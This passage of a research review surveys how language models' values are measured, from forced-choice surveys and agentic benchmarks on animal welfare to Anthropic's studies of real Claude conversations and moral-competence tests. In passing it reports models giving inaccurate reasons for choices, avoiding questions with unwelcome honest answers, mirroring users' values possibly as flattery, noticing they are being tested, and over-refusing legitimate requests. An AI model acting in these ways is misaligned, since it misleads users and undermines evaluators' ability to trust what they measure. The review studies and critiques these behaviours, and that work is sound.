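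If models and the average person favour almost exactly the same options, as in the last row, the options themselves may explain the choices. For example, a cautious action may be the best advice for many people who post on Reddit, whatever the respondent's own priorities. Individual people did differ much more than models, with correlations between pairs ranging from −0.79 to 0.98. But each person answered only about 107 scenarios, while most models answered all 15,000, so chance accounts for some of that spread.

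A failure to understand the values doesn't explain the gap. When given a named value and asked to find the option that fitted it best, four of the models succeeded 88.7 per cent of the time. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who held the value.

### Giving advice and giving reasons

Users usually ask for advice in their own words and get a free-form answer. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* extends the work of Shen and colleagues to this situation. The study gave models 4,941 requests for advice and had them state which of the ten values a reply should encourage or discourage. The models then answered each request twice, once directly and once after a four-step analysis. GPT-4o's replies matched its stated values with an average F1 of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for random labels.

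When the models reasoned before replying, the match between their stated values and their replies got slightly worse for three of the four, by about 0.04, and slightly better for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4o often mentioned power, achievement and stimulation in its analyses but left them out of its replies. The paper calls this "pseudo-deliberation", but a reply can leave out a value without acting against it. The scoring treats an unmentioned value as neutral, so a model that favours security gets a mismatch when it gives advice unrelated to security. The automatic scorer also made substantial errors, which would lower the measured match.

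Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared choices with stated reasons. They asked eight model configurations to choose, for example, between two drugs that each had a low, medium or high rating for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model also named the attribute that mattered most. From 400 such problems per theme, the researchers estimated how much weight the model gave each attribute:

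P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄)))

Each d is the difference between options A and B on one attribute, and each β is the weight of that attribute. The attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice counts as the driver. Suppose safety has a weight of 1 and efficacy has a weight of 0.8. If drug A is one step safer and two steps more effective, efficacy is the driver, because it contributes 1.6 while safety contributes 1.

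The fitted weights predicted 80.4 per cent of choices in new problems, but the attribute the model named matched the one that drove the choice only 61 per cent of the time. Even 61 per cent is less impressive than it looks, since at most three of the four attributes can favour an option and naming one of those at random would often be right. But when two attributes contribute almost equally, either is a fair answer. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, so they weren't just making up reasons. The experiment suggests that a model can have orderly priorities and still describe them inaccurately, so a tester shouldn't treat its explanation as a record of what drove the choice.

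### Having to do the chosen task

In all these studies, the choice had no consequences for the model. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Revealed Preferences* that such choices are still stated preferences, even when the model is told that it controls a runaway trolley. They had 20 models each choose between two tasks and then start on the chosen one.

In one experiment, models chose between a short task and one twice as long, such as putting 10 or 20 items in alphabetical order. They tended to choose the short version more often for tedious tasks like this one than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors, and the difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome scored 310 points lower on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, which means a model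 would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 per cent of the time.

A questionnaire on honesty would probably miss this tendency, because a model can tell the truth whenever someone asks and still prefer to answer a different question. Wang and colleagues did not ask the models what they valued, so they measured conduct but not whether it differed from stated values. The models themselves judged which questions had unwelcome answers, and their labels agreed only moderately. It is also unclear whether writing a longer list is a burden to a model as it is to a person. The design does at least record how a model acts when its choice takes effect, although few users would offer it a choice of questions.

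### The same choice in another kind of text

A model's conduct can also depend on its task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the method of Mazeika and colleagues but told the model it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. A fifth, neutral version contained only the question. The model could reason briefly within its task before choosing. Five models compared 50 outcomes, including saving lives in different regions, gaining money, rescuing animals and stopping an AI system's shutdown.

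The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. Nuclear war, for example, ranked as bad in both the school essay and Reddit contexts. But 60.8 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

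Exchange rates between outcomes shifted more. Trhlik and colleagues divided one outcome's utility by another's in each of five contexts, then compared the largest ratio with the smallest. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest. For example, an outcome worth twice as much as another in one context could be worth almost five times as much in a different context. Part of this gap comes from the method, because random error alone would make the largest of five estimates exceed the smallest. Between two contexts, the ratio typically changed by a factor of 1.55. The ratios also become unstable when an outcome's utility is close to zero, which the researchers defined as the value of "no change".

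The researchers ran a separate experiment to check whether ordinary prompt variation could cause shifts like these. Models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which was more democratic or had "better vibes". For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context made a significant difference in 37 per cent of comparisons, paraphrasing in 10 per cent, and changing the temperature in 5 per cent, about what chance would produce. This is good evidence that context matters more than wording for country rankings, but the researchers ran this check on only one model.

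The neutral prompt, which contained only the question, also skewed the models' answers. With this prompt, all five models leaned more towards richer countries than they did on average across the five contexts. When writing the video script, they leaned more towards poorer ones. Most earlier studies of this kind used only the bare question, so their results may apply only to that setting.

In an exploratory test without the forced choice, nine models each wrote 2,500 texts on 100 topics in the five contexts. The researchers scored the texts for emotions and personality traits, then ranked the models on each trait. The rankings from different contexts agreed moderately, with an average Kendall's W of 0.66, where unrelated rankings would average 0.2. But the models' scores typically differed by only 0.3 percentage points, so a model could move several places without any noticeable change in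 its writing. The traits are also not values, so the result is little evidence of whether a ranking by values would stay similar across contexts.

### One long conversation or many short ones

Most value tests start a new conversation for every question, whereas people often use chatbots for many turns. Hosseini and colleagues ran their healthcare experiment both ways. In the main version, a model dealt with a series of patients in one continuing chat, as the people in the original study had done in one session. In the other, the model received each question in a separate prompt, without access to the rest.

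Random allocation of the kidney fell from 83 per cent of decisions in the continuing chat to 64 per cent with separate prompts. It remained the most common choice, so the researchers' main conclusion holds in both formats. However, the two tests give quite different estimates of how often a model would favour one patient over another.

The models' close match with people's ratings of responsibility also depended partly on the format. With separate prompts, the models' average rating fell from about 4.4 to about 4.0 on the five-point scale. There is no human data for separate questions, so people's ratings might have shifted in the same way.

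Two explanations for the drop in random allocation seem possible. A model that has answered "decide randomly" for one patient may repeat that answer for the next, or the questions about fairness in the same chat may influence its later decisions. Separate prompts remove both influences. Using one chat per patient would distinguish between them, because it would keep the questions about that patient but remove the earlier cases.

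When models talk to each other, the order in which they speak also influences what they say. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 disputes for up to four rounds. They chose the disputes that had most divided commenters on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong.

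In one format, two models gave their verdicts at the same time and then saw each other's. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 3.1 per cent of its debates with Claude and 0.6 per cent of those with Gemini, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28 to 41 per cent of their debates. In the second format, the models took turns, so later speakers had already seen the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1 and Gemini both conformed strongly in this format, and speaking order had a large effect on their verdicts. GPT-4.1 may therefore be more likely to follow another model's verdict before it has given its own than after.

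### From an elephant trek to a booking agent

Tests of concern for animals have moved from single questions to conversations and tasks, and the results have changed too. An early test, ANIMA, has 26 questions covering 13 aspects of moral reasoning about animals, according to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026). One question is written as if from a tourist in Thailand choosing between an elephant trek and an elephant sanctuary.

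In a 2026 critique, *Current ethical benchmarks leave a trail of breadcrumbs*, the Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter argues that this question reveals the expected answer. People who write about treks and sanctuaries together are mostly animal advocates, so a model only has to continue a familiar pattern. In its reasoning, DeepSeek V3 described the question as a common dilemma for tourists and inferred that the user wanted help with an ethical choice. The argument is plausible, but its evidence is a web search and a single run of one model.

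The critique recommends hiding the ethical issue in a realistic conversation or task. MANTA does this by having a user object to the model's concern for animals over several turns, for example on economic or cultural grounds. Travel Agent Compassion (TAC) does it by giving the model tools for booking holidays. The newsletter reports that models with near-perfect ANIMA scores do much worse on both tests, and that models which condemned the elephant trek in ANIMA booked it in TAC.

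Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, ran TAC on ten models. In each of its 13 scenarios, a user asks for an experience, such as an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, without mentioning animals. The model chooses among six to eight options, at least one of which exploits animals. The researchers varied the prices, ratings and order of the options, and ran each version three times. Booking at random would avoid harm to animals 65 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7 per cent of the time, and the other nine models between 19 and 40 per cent.

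Scores below 65 per cent don't prove indifference to animals. The researchers designed the harmful option to be the best match for the request, so an agent that only tried to please the customer would also score below chance. A model might also give some weight to animals but more to the customer's wishes. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations without knowing what human travel agents would book. The contrast with ANIMA has the same weakness, because a tourist who asks which of two outings to choose invites an opinion, while the customers in TAC ask for a booking.

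When the researchers changed the company description in the prompt to that of an ethical travel firm that cares about people, animals and places, every model avoided harmful options more often, by 17 to 77 percentage points. The models could therefore recognise the harm but often didn't act on it by default. Scores also varied widely between scenarios. On average, models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83 per cent of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1 per cent. A tester who had used either scenario alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion about captive sea animals in general. Models tended to avoid activities for which a larger share of public discussion concerns animal welfare, which fits the suspicion raised in the newsletter that they follow familiar patterns.

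*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh et al., 2026) tested whether nine models would use extra fuel to avoid harming animals while driving tractors to bring in a corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually took 2 of the tractor's 208 units of fuel. Rocks and hay bales served as controls. Hitting a rock damaged the tractor, and all the models avoided rocks almost perfectly, so a failure to understand how to steer can't explain the animal deaths. Hay bales showed whether a model avoided obstacles in general. GPT-5.6 Sol spared nearly all the animals, but it also steered around the bales to avoid damaging them, so its record is weak evidence of concern for animals.

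The briefing affected kill rates more than anything else. When it told the drivers that their morality would count towards their score, without mentioning animals, five of the six models that reasoned before answering had kill rates below 6 per cent. When the researchers removed this statement, all six had rates above 84 per cent. Even with the statement included, adding four lines on how the tractor worked raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 3 to 18 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 4 to 39 per cent. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference.

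The two tests of conduct also rank models differently. Of the four models with results on both, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on TAC and worst on HarvestBench. Four models are too few to say how closely the tests are related, but Brazilek and colleagues note that they measure different things. TAC tests whether a model notices a harm that nobody has pointed out, while HarvestBench tests whether it will give something up to avoid a harm it has been shown. Making a test more realistic therefore doesn't reveal a single true level of concern for animals.

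Realistic tests are also meant to keep models from recognising that they are being tested. Recognising a test doesn't help a model solve a maths problem, but it can change how the model behaves when the test is about values. An automated check of 3,120 TAC transcripts found no sign that models had recognised the test, but such a check detects only what a model writes down, and it can miss even that. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter describes one model's remark that TAC's stored search results didn't match its knowledge of the world. The automated judge missed the remark, and a researcher found it by chance. Records of real use largely avoid the problem of models recognising a test.

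### Inconsistency or sensitivity to context

The weight of a value can properly depend on the circumstances. A model that behaves differently in two settings can therefore still be consistent, provided the change in setting gives a reason to act differently.

The healthcare study contains changes of both kinds. On a seven-point scale, the models' average rating of a patient's responsibility for harmful behaviour was 6.38 when the patient knew the risks and 3.87 when the patient had no way of finding out. Informed choice is a widely accepted reason to judge someone differently, so this difference looks like proper sensitivity to context. People's average ratings differed by only 0.03 across the same conditions, so similarity to human ratings is not a good test of that sensitivity. Whether a case comes up in a new chat or after seventeen others makes no moral difference, so the change in random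 allocation between the two formats is better evidence of inconsistency.

The same study offers more evidence that the models' random allocation reflects a view about fairness rather than a gap between judgement and action. In 279 decisions, a model rated the patient as highly responsible but still allocated the kidney at random. Of the explanations for these decisions, 97 per cent accepted that responsibility and then appealed to fairness. The models also rated allocation by behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 compared with 3.9 on the seven-point scale. Freedman and Toni's results are a reason not to rely on the explanations alone, but the separate fairness ratings support the same interpretation.

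Trhlik and colleagues' contexts are harder to classify. The expected readers are relevant if the model is deciding which outcome a Reddit post should favour, but not if it is deciding which outcome is better. The researchers can't tell whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what the user wanted. A follow-up could ask, in every context, which outcome the text should favour and which outcome is better. If a model has stable values, only its answer to the first question should change between contexts.

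As with changes of wording, a good test includes some changes of setting that should affect the answer and some that should not. People who haven't seen the models' answers can judge beforehand which changes should matter and in what direction the answer should move. On contested questions the judges will sometimes disagree about whether a change is relevant, and testers should report those cases separately instead of counting them as errors.

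Considering what a choice costs can also help interpret a model's conduct. Removing the moral instruction from HarvestBench gave the drivers less reason to think about morality, but it didn't change what happened to the animals. A model that gives the animals' lives even a little weight should still go around them when the detour is free, as about 22 per cent of detours were. With kill rates above 84 per cent, the models probably turned down some free detours, which is hard to explain if they had a small but stable concern for animals that the cost of fuel outweighed.

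## Values observed in real conversations

Every test described so far starts with a researcher deciding what to ask. Researchers can also study a model's values by recording those expressed in replies it has already written to users. Anthropic, which develops Claude, built a tool called Clio for this kind of analysis. Anthropic notes that ordinary tests rely on knowing in advance what to look for, whereas Clio looks for patterns in the conversations themselves.

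### From 700,000 conversations to 3,307 values

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) was the first large-scale study of the values a language model expresses in real conversations. It used a random sample of 700,000 conversations that people on Claude's Free and Pro plans had between 18 and 25 February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled 91 per cent of them. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read the conversations and the researchers saw only combined results.

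The researchers first removed conversations in which values could hardly matter. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku to rate each conversation on a four-level scale, from questions with a verifiable answer ("Is this HTML markup valid?") to matters of personal preference ("Should I become a vegetarian?"). They kept the two most subjective levels, which left 308,210 conversations, or 44 per cent of the total.

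Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values the assistant demonstrated in each conversation, in one to four words each. It was instructed to look for places where the assistant helped the user pursue a value, introduced a consideration the user hadn't mentioned, or redirected a request. For example, if a user complained that their job wasn't the one they signed up for, advice to reshape the role would suggest "personal agency", while advice to use the situation to build new skills would suggest "professional growth". Sonnet also listed the values users stated outright and classified how the assistant responded to users' values. Haiku identified the task.

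This produced 3,307 different labels for Claude's values. A clustering program grouped labels with similar meanings, a Claude model named the groups, and the researchers corrected the names by hand. Repeating the process gave 266 groups, then 26, then the five in the table.

| Category | Share of all value mentions | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | efficiency, quality, getting things done |
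| Epistemic | 22.2% | rigour, logical consistency, learning |
| Social | 21.4% | respect, community, relationships |
| Protective | 13.9% | safety, security, preventing harm |
| Personal | 11.1% | authenticity, autonomy, personal growth |

### What a label can mean

Huang and colleagues also ran their prompts on a few conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, and published the results. In one conversation, a user asked for proof that currency trading is forbidden in Islam. The assistant said that scholars disagree and twice advised consulting a scholar. The resulting labels were "epistemic humility", "religious respect", "neutrality" and "deference to expertise", which seem fair.

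In another conversation, a seller of artificial food asked for shorter product titles. It also counted as subjective, and its labels were "helpfulness", "efficiency", "clarity" and "practical competence". But the user had asked for short, clear titles, so the assistant was following instructions. A label may describe the request more than what the model would favour if left to choose. The same problem arises when a model writes a prayer for someone. Huang and colleagues note that "religious devotion" guides such a text, but it's unclear whether to attribute that value to the model.

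Six people checked the labels on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They accepted the labels for Claude's values in 98.8 per cent of cases, those for users' values in 93.8 per cent, and those for the type of response in 90.0 per cent. These figures are less reassuring because the reviewers judged existing labels instead of assigning their own. People who label values independently, as in the study of Russian texts, agree much less often. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether their reviewers agreed with one another. The check also covered only about 320 labels, roughly four per conversation, which is far too few to test most of the 3,307 values.

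Using Claude to read Claude's replies may add its own bias. The researchers acknowledge that a model trained to be helpful may tend to find helpfulness, but they also suggest that it may be better at recognising the principles behind such replies. Testing these possibilities would require having another developer's model label the same conversations, in addition to the usual checks on automatic scorers.

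### Values that recur and values tied to a task

The five most common value labels in the subjective conversations were "helpfulness" (23.4 per cent of conversations), "professionalism" (22.9), "transparency" (17.4), "clarity" (16.6) and "thoroughness" (14.3). Together they made up nearly a quarter of all mentions. Three quarters of the labels each appeared in fewer than about 125 conversations, or less than 0.04 per cent.

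Transparency, helpfulness and thoroughness also varied least from task to task. Huang and colleagues suggest that these may be values in Schwartz's sense, which hold across situations. A simpler explanation is that they describe an assistant's job and so might appear in any task.

Other values were closely tied to a task. "Healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" came up disproportionately in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in conversations about the ethics of technology. To find such links, the researchers compared how often a value and a task occurred together (O) with how often they would do so by chance (E). If the value makes up a share p of all the observations and the task a share q, the *adjusted residual* is:

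r = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − p) × (1 − q))

Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 value mentions are "historical accuracy" and 2,000 of the 100,000 come from discussions of history. By chance, about 20 mentions of "historical accuracy" would come from those discussions. If 120 do, the residual is about 22.7, well above the 4.33 that Huang and colleagues required for significance. Yet "historical accuracy" would still make up only 6 per cent of the value mentions in those discussions. The residual also grows with the amount of data, and ten times as many mentions in the same proportions would raise it to about 72. A larger residual mainly shows that an association is harder to explain by chance, although Huang and colleagues treat it as a stronger association.

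### Support, reframing and resistance

The researchers sorted Claude's responses to users' values into six types, plus a category for conversations in which the user expressed no values. The second column below shows the shares with that category excluded.

| Response to the user's values | All subjective conversations | Those where the user expressed values |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 43.9% |
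| Mild support | 14.5% | 22.6% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% | 14.9% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 4.7% |

Claude most often reframed values in conversations about mental health and relationships. For example, it might respond to a wish for self-improvement with emotional validation. It showed strong resistance mostly when users wanted harmful or unethical content.

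Anthropic's *Values in the wild*, a web summary of the study, suggests that strong resistance might reveal Claude's "deepest, most immovable values". But the study's instructions counted every refusal as strong resistance, and many of the refused requests probably broke Anthropic's usage policy. Strong resistance may therefore show only which rules Anthropic most firmly trained Claude to follow.

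When Claude supported a user's values, it expressed one of the same values in about 20 per cent of conversations, compared with 1.2 per cent when it strongly resisted them. Some of this mirroring could be flattery and some good advice, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell the two apart from the data. A tester could distinguish them by sending the same request with different user values attached and checking whether the advice changed when it shouldn't.

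Studying real conversations requires no test questions for the model under study, but the results still depend on how the researchers worded their instructions to the labelling model. When it listed only values that users had stated explicitly, it found no user values in 54.9 per cent of conversations. When it classified Claude's responses, its instructions also covered values that users "strongly" implied, and the share of conversations without any fell to 35.7 per cent.

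### Comparing models that get different requests

Testers can ask every model the same questions, but people bring different requests to different models in real use. Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted users' values about three times as often as the models in the main sample, but its users also asked for much more academic and creative writing. Huang and colleagues therefore compared the models within two kinds of task.

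| | Main sample | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong resistance, all tasks | 3.0% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Strong resistance, creative writing | 9.4% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Strong resistance, software | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Strong support, all tasks | 28.2% | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| Strong support, creative writing | 40.2% | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| Strong support, software | 12.5% | 15.6% | 10.2% |

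Huang and colleagues conclude that Opus remained more "values-laden" when models were compared on the same task. Opus did show more support in creative writing, but it showed less resistance in both tasks. Its high overall resistance rate must come from other tasks, where either the model or its users' requests could be responsible.

Anthropic's July 2026 follow-up, *Claude’s values across models and languages*, controls for more of these differences. It covers 309,815 subjective conversations, divided equally among three newer models and the 20 most common languages. The researchers merged the 3,307 labels into 339 and had a model mark each as present or absent in each conversation. They then adjusted statistically for task, topic and the user's values, and looked for values that tended to appear together.

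The analysis produced four axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most cautious of the three models, often warning of risks unprompted, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the warmest and most deferential. The two differed by 0.38 standard deviations on the first axis. If both models' positions are normally distributed with the same spread, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61 per cent of the time. The average difference is real, but it is a poor predictor of any one reply. The four axes together account for only 15 per cent of the variation left after the adjustments.

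Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian, so two people who asked about the same business plan in different languages might get different impressions of its quality. However, adjusting for differences between requests can't account for those the labels miss, and the labelling model may interpret politeness differently in different languages. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, Anthropic tested the labels on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but couldn't rule out some remaining bias. Sending identical requests in each language would test the effect of language more directly.

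Anthropic is encouraged that the profiles match how its staff and users describe the models. The Decoder points out that this is not an independent check, since Anthropic had itself described the models this way.

### Who can check the records

Outsiders can download the 2025 study's list of values and their frequencies, but they can't rerun the analysis on the private conversations. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel on company usage reports in general: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Companies also choose what to report. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that recent usage reports from two companies don't mention erotic conversations, despite ample evidence that people have them.

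In a pilot programme, Anthropic (2026) let three outside groups ask their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations each. Claude answered the questions for every conversation, and the groups received only totals and descriptions of clusters. None of the projects studied values specifically, but they exposed problems that would affect a study of values. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will find an answer even when a conversation contains none. For instance, it might infer from a request for book recommendations that a user prefers sitting still when the question is about the user's attitude to running. This is the same forced-choice problem, and a similar remedy is to include an explicit "nothing notable" option. Claude also tends to describe minor faults in strong terms, such as "uncritical sycophancy" for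 agreeing with a user. Anthropic withdrew one question because its wording had probably produced misleading clusters.

Public records of conversations let anyone check the labels against the text, but they are older or smaller. WildChat has just over a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, collected between April 2023 and May 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). Anthropic found that WildChat leans towards casual and creative use, so some questions that worked well on it gave misleading results on Claude's conversations. The AI Observatory covers 52 models but has only 24,521 conversations.

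Even a large sample misses rare events. A kind of conversation that occurs once in a million has only about an even chance of appearing in a sample of 700,000, and Clio removes anything found in just one or a few conversations. Huang and colleagues did find traces of "dominance" and "amorality", mostly in about 0.01 per cent of conversations, and suspect these came from users bypassing Claude's safeguards. Conversations with more ordinary high stakes are well represented. Anthropic reports that over half of the conversations in *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), the Stanford group's study from the pilot, involved tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo.

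### Tests built from real requests

A researcher can keep some of this realism and still give every model the same prompts. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench* from 1.77 million opening prompts in five collections of real chats, including WildChat. They identified 212 political issues and 3,916 ways of asking for help with writing. They turned each request into a template by removing the topic and any slant but keeping the spelling. For example, a request for a "positive poeem" mocking Donald Trump became "write me a poeem about" followed by a blank. Combining every template with neutral, positive and negative versions of every issue gives 2,490,576 prompts.

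They tested eight models from 2024 on a subset with 1,000 templates. One of them, Llama 3.1 70B, also classified every text, including its own, as for, against, neutral or a refusal. Given neutral prompts, each model was consistent on more than 70 per cent of the issues, meaning that at least half of its texts on an issue took the same position. GPT-4o-mini was consistent on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of those its position was for or against. It was consistently neutral on the ethics of abortion, but favoured gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions.

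Some of that contrast may come from the phrasing of the issues. The five issues on which GPT-4o-mini was most reliably neutral are all phrased as a debate, a comparison or an effect, such as "the ethics of abortion" or "the societal impact of AI". The five on which it was most favourable are phrased as a cause or an activity, such as "helping the homeless". An essay on "the ethics of gender-inclusive language" might have been more balanced. The phrasing affects comparisons between issues but not between models, because all the models received the same phrases. The models' positions were nearly identical, except that the Chinese model Qwen was more favourable to China's political system and more neutral on its internet restrictions.

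IssueBench can't show how often users encounter these positions, because it gives all templates equal weight and removes the slant that many real users put into their requests. Its advantage over private records is that anyone can run it on a new model, including before release.

### A different picture from questionnaires

Huang and colleagues matched each of Schwartz's values to a counterpart in their taxonomy. But more than half of Claude's value mentions were practical or epistemic, and few human value questionnaires cover epistemic values. For example, the Portrait Values Questionnaire can measure how a model rates tradition or hedonism, but not whether it expresses uncertainty when someone asks for legal advice.

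Researchers can use questionnaires to ask how important a value is, whereas conversation records show how often it comes up. Professionalism appeared in more than a fifth of conversations, but that doesn't mean Claude would put it before preventing harm, which matters in fewer of them. Conflicts between values are better evidence of which one takes priority, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues used this taxonomy to create requests that require trade-offs between values.

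On politics, the two approaches partly agree. Forced-choice tests mostly place chat models on the left. Röttger and colleagues compared the positions models took in ordinary texts on 20 issues with those of American voters on a political website. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the issues. The voters were volunteers and the issues may not be representative, but this result supports a left lean better than another questionnaire would, because the models were doing ordinary writing and could stay neutral.

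The lean also had less influence on what users could get than one might expect from a position on a chart. When the prompt specified a side, most of GPT-4o-mini's texts took that side on 167 of the 212 issues for positive prompts and on 197 for negative prompts. However, the texts often added a point for the other side, and wholly critical texts were harder to get on issues the model viewed more favourably by default.

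## Grading reasons and balance instead of verdicts

Suppose someone asks three models whether to move a parent with early dementia into a care home. The first recommends the move because the parent has twice left the stove on, but acknowledges that the parent wants to stay at home. The second weighs the same facts and recommends a carer at home. The third recommends the care home because it will be less trouble for the family. A test that grades verdicts gives the first and third models the same grade, although the third's answer ignores the parent's interests.

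On a contested question, a tester can grade whether a model notices the relevant considerations, weighs them sensibly, responds when the facts change, and represents opposing views fairly, instead of grading its verdict. Few tests do this. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on models' moral abilities. All but one elicited verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer, such as the judgement of a crowd or an expert. Only 33 asked for justifications, 23 examined whether models could weigh the morally relevant facts, and 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable regardless of whether it matched a reference.

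In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar counts a response as reasonable if it is well reasoned and falls within a socially acceptable range, so several verdicts can meet this standard.

### Moral performance and moral competence

In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues published a plan in *Nature* for testing models' moral abilities. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham publication, their central distinction is between *moral performance*, the ability to produce morally appropriate answers, and *moral competence*, the ability to produce them based on morally relevant considerations. The difference matters for prediction because a model that recommends care homes for their convenience will often give acceptable advice, but it will also recommend a convenient home that neglects its residents.

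Three things make moral competence hard to test. First, models have been trained on most published moral test questions and the commentary on them, so a good answer may only imitate moral reasoning. Second, many considerations can matter in one case, and their relevance depends on context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but acceptable when planning a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. Third, moral norms vary between cultures, so no single answer key works everywhere. Haas and colleagues suggest that this may require an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

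They propose adversarial tests, which try to expose imitation, and confirmatory tests, which look for positive evidence of competence. An adversarial question should be new to the model and mislead it if it relies on familiar patterns. The *Nature* paper's example involves artificial insemination and an unusual family tie. Moore and Gottlieb's lecture slides, *Moral evaluations*, present two versions of such a case. In both, a man's father helps the man's wife conceive, so the baby would be the man's half-sibling. In one, the father insists on sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic with everyone's consent. A model that only associates the family relationships with incest might condemn both.

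A confirmatory test could vary the facts of the lie to a spouse. The model should object if the lie conceals an affair and accept it if it conceals a party, but its answer shouldn't change with the day of the week. If the model passed many such variations, the tester would have evidence that its answers depend on the purpose of the lie.

Lazar describes a larger experiment of this type, run with Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali. They wrote requests for help in getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, and added control requests that a model would be right to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition. Grok helped with many of the clearly harmful requests as well as the harmless ones. Claude and Gemini were better at distinguishing between the two. A refusal rate alone would have made GPT look principled and Grok look permissive,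 without showing that neither's responses depended much on whether the rule deserved obedience. The researchers had to decide which rules were unjust, and some users would disagree with them.

### When nobody has picked out the relevant facts

The care-home question is easier than the family's real situation because it includes a relevant detail, the stove, and already leaves out irrelevant ones, such as the colour of the kitchen. Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper in which models had to pick out the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information.

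Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested what happens when the relevant facts are less obvious. They began with 12 vignettes from published studies. Six models and 22 members of the public identified which features of a case mattered, how much, and why, then gave a conclusion and listed what further information would help. Another 590 people compared pairs of answers without knowing which came from models.

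For the second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 new cases from unpublished stories. They removed morally loaded language and left the relevant facts among irrelevant details. They also recruited 586 new assessors and a group of professional philosophers, and used answers from nine of the philosophers. The table converts their results for the first task, identifying the relevant features, into the share of comparisons each system should win against members of the public. A dash means the difference could be due to chance.

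| System | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Philosophers | not tested | – |

On the published cases, no model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks. On the new cases, three models did worse at identifying what mattered, and two of these, Claude and Gemini, were also worse at weighing it. No model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or drawing conclusions, and Gemini was better at spotting missing information. The weakness was therefore in identifying and weighing what matters, steps that are already partly done for the model in ordinary vignettes.

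The experiments can't establish that irrelevant detail caused the reversal, because the stories also changed. The published cases may have been in the models' training data, for example. The comparison also favoured people, since the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer. They did this in both experiments, so it doesn't explain the change between them. The philosophers did no better than the public, which may mean that training in philosophy doesn't help with everyday cases, or that the assessors couldn't recognise better reasoning.

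Lazar, who co-authored the study, now considers its dataset too small. A follow-up by the same group, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026), used 1,000 machine-written cases and eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case, first with the case alone and then with an emotional anecdote, extra details or an unrelated chat added. A program scored how similar the two lists were in meaning. Average similarity was 0.80 to 0.86, whereas lists for unrelated cases averaged 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. The score for a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, fell to about the level of unrelated cases in several conditions, so the measure can detect a failure.

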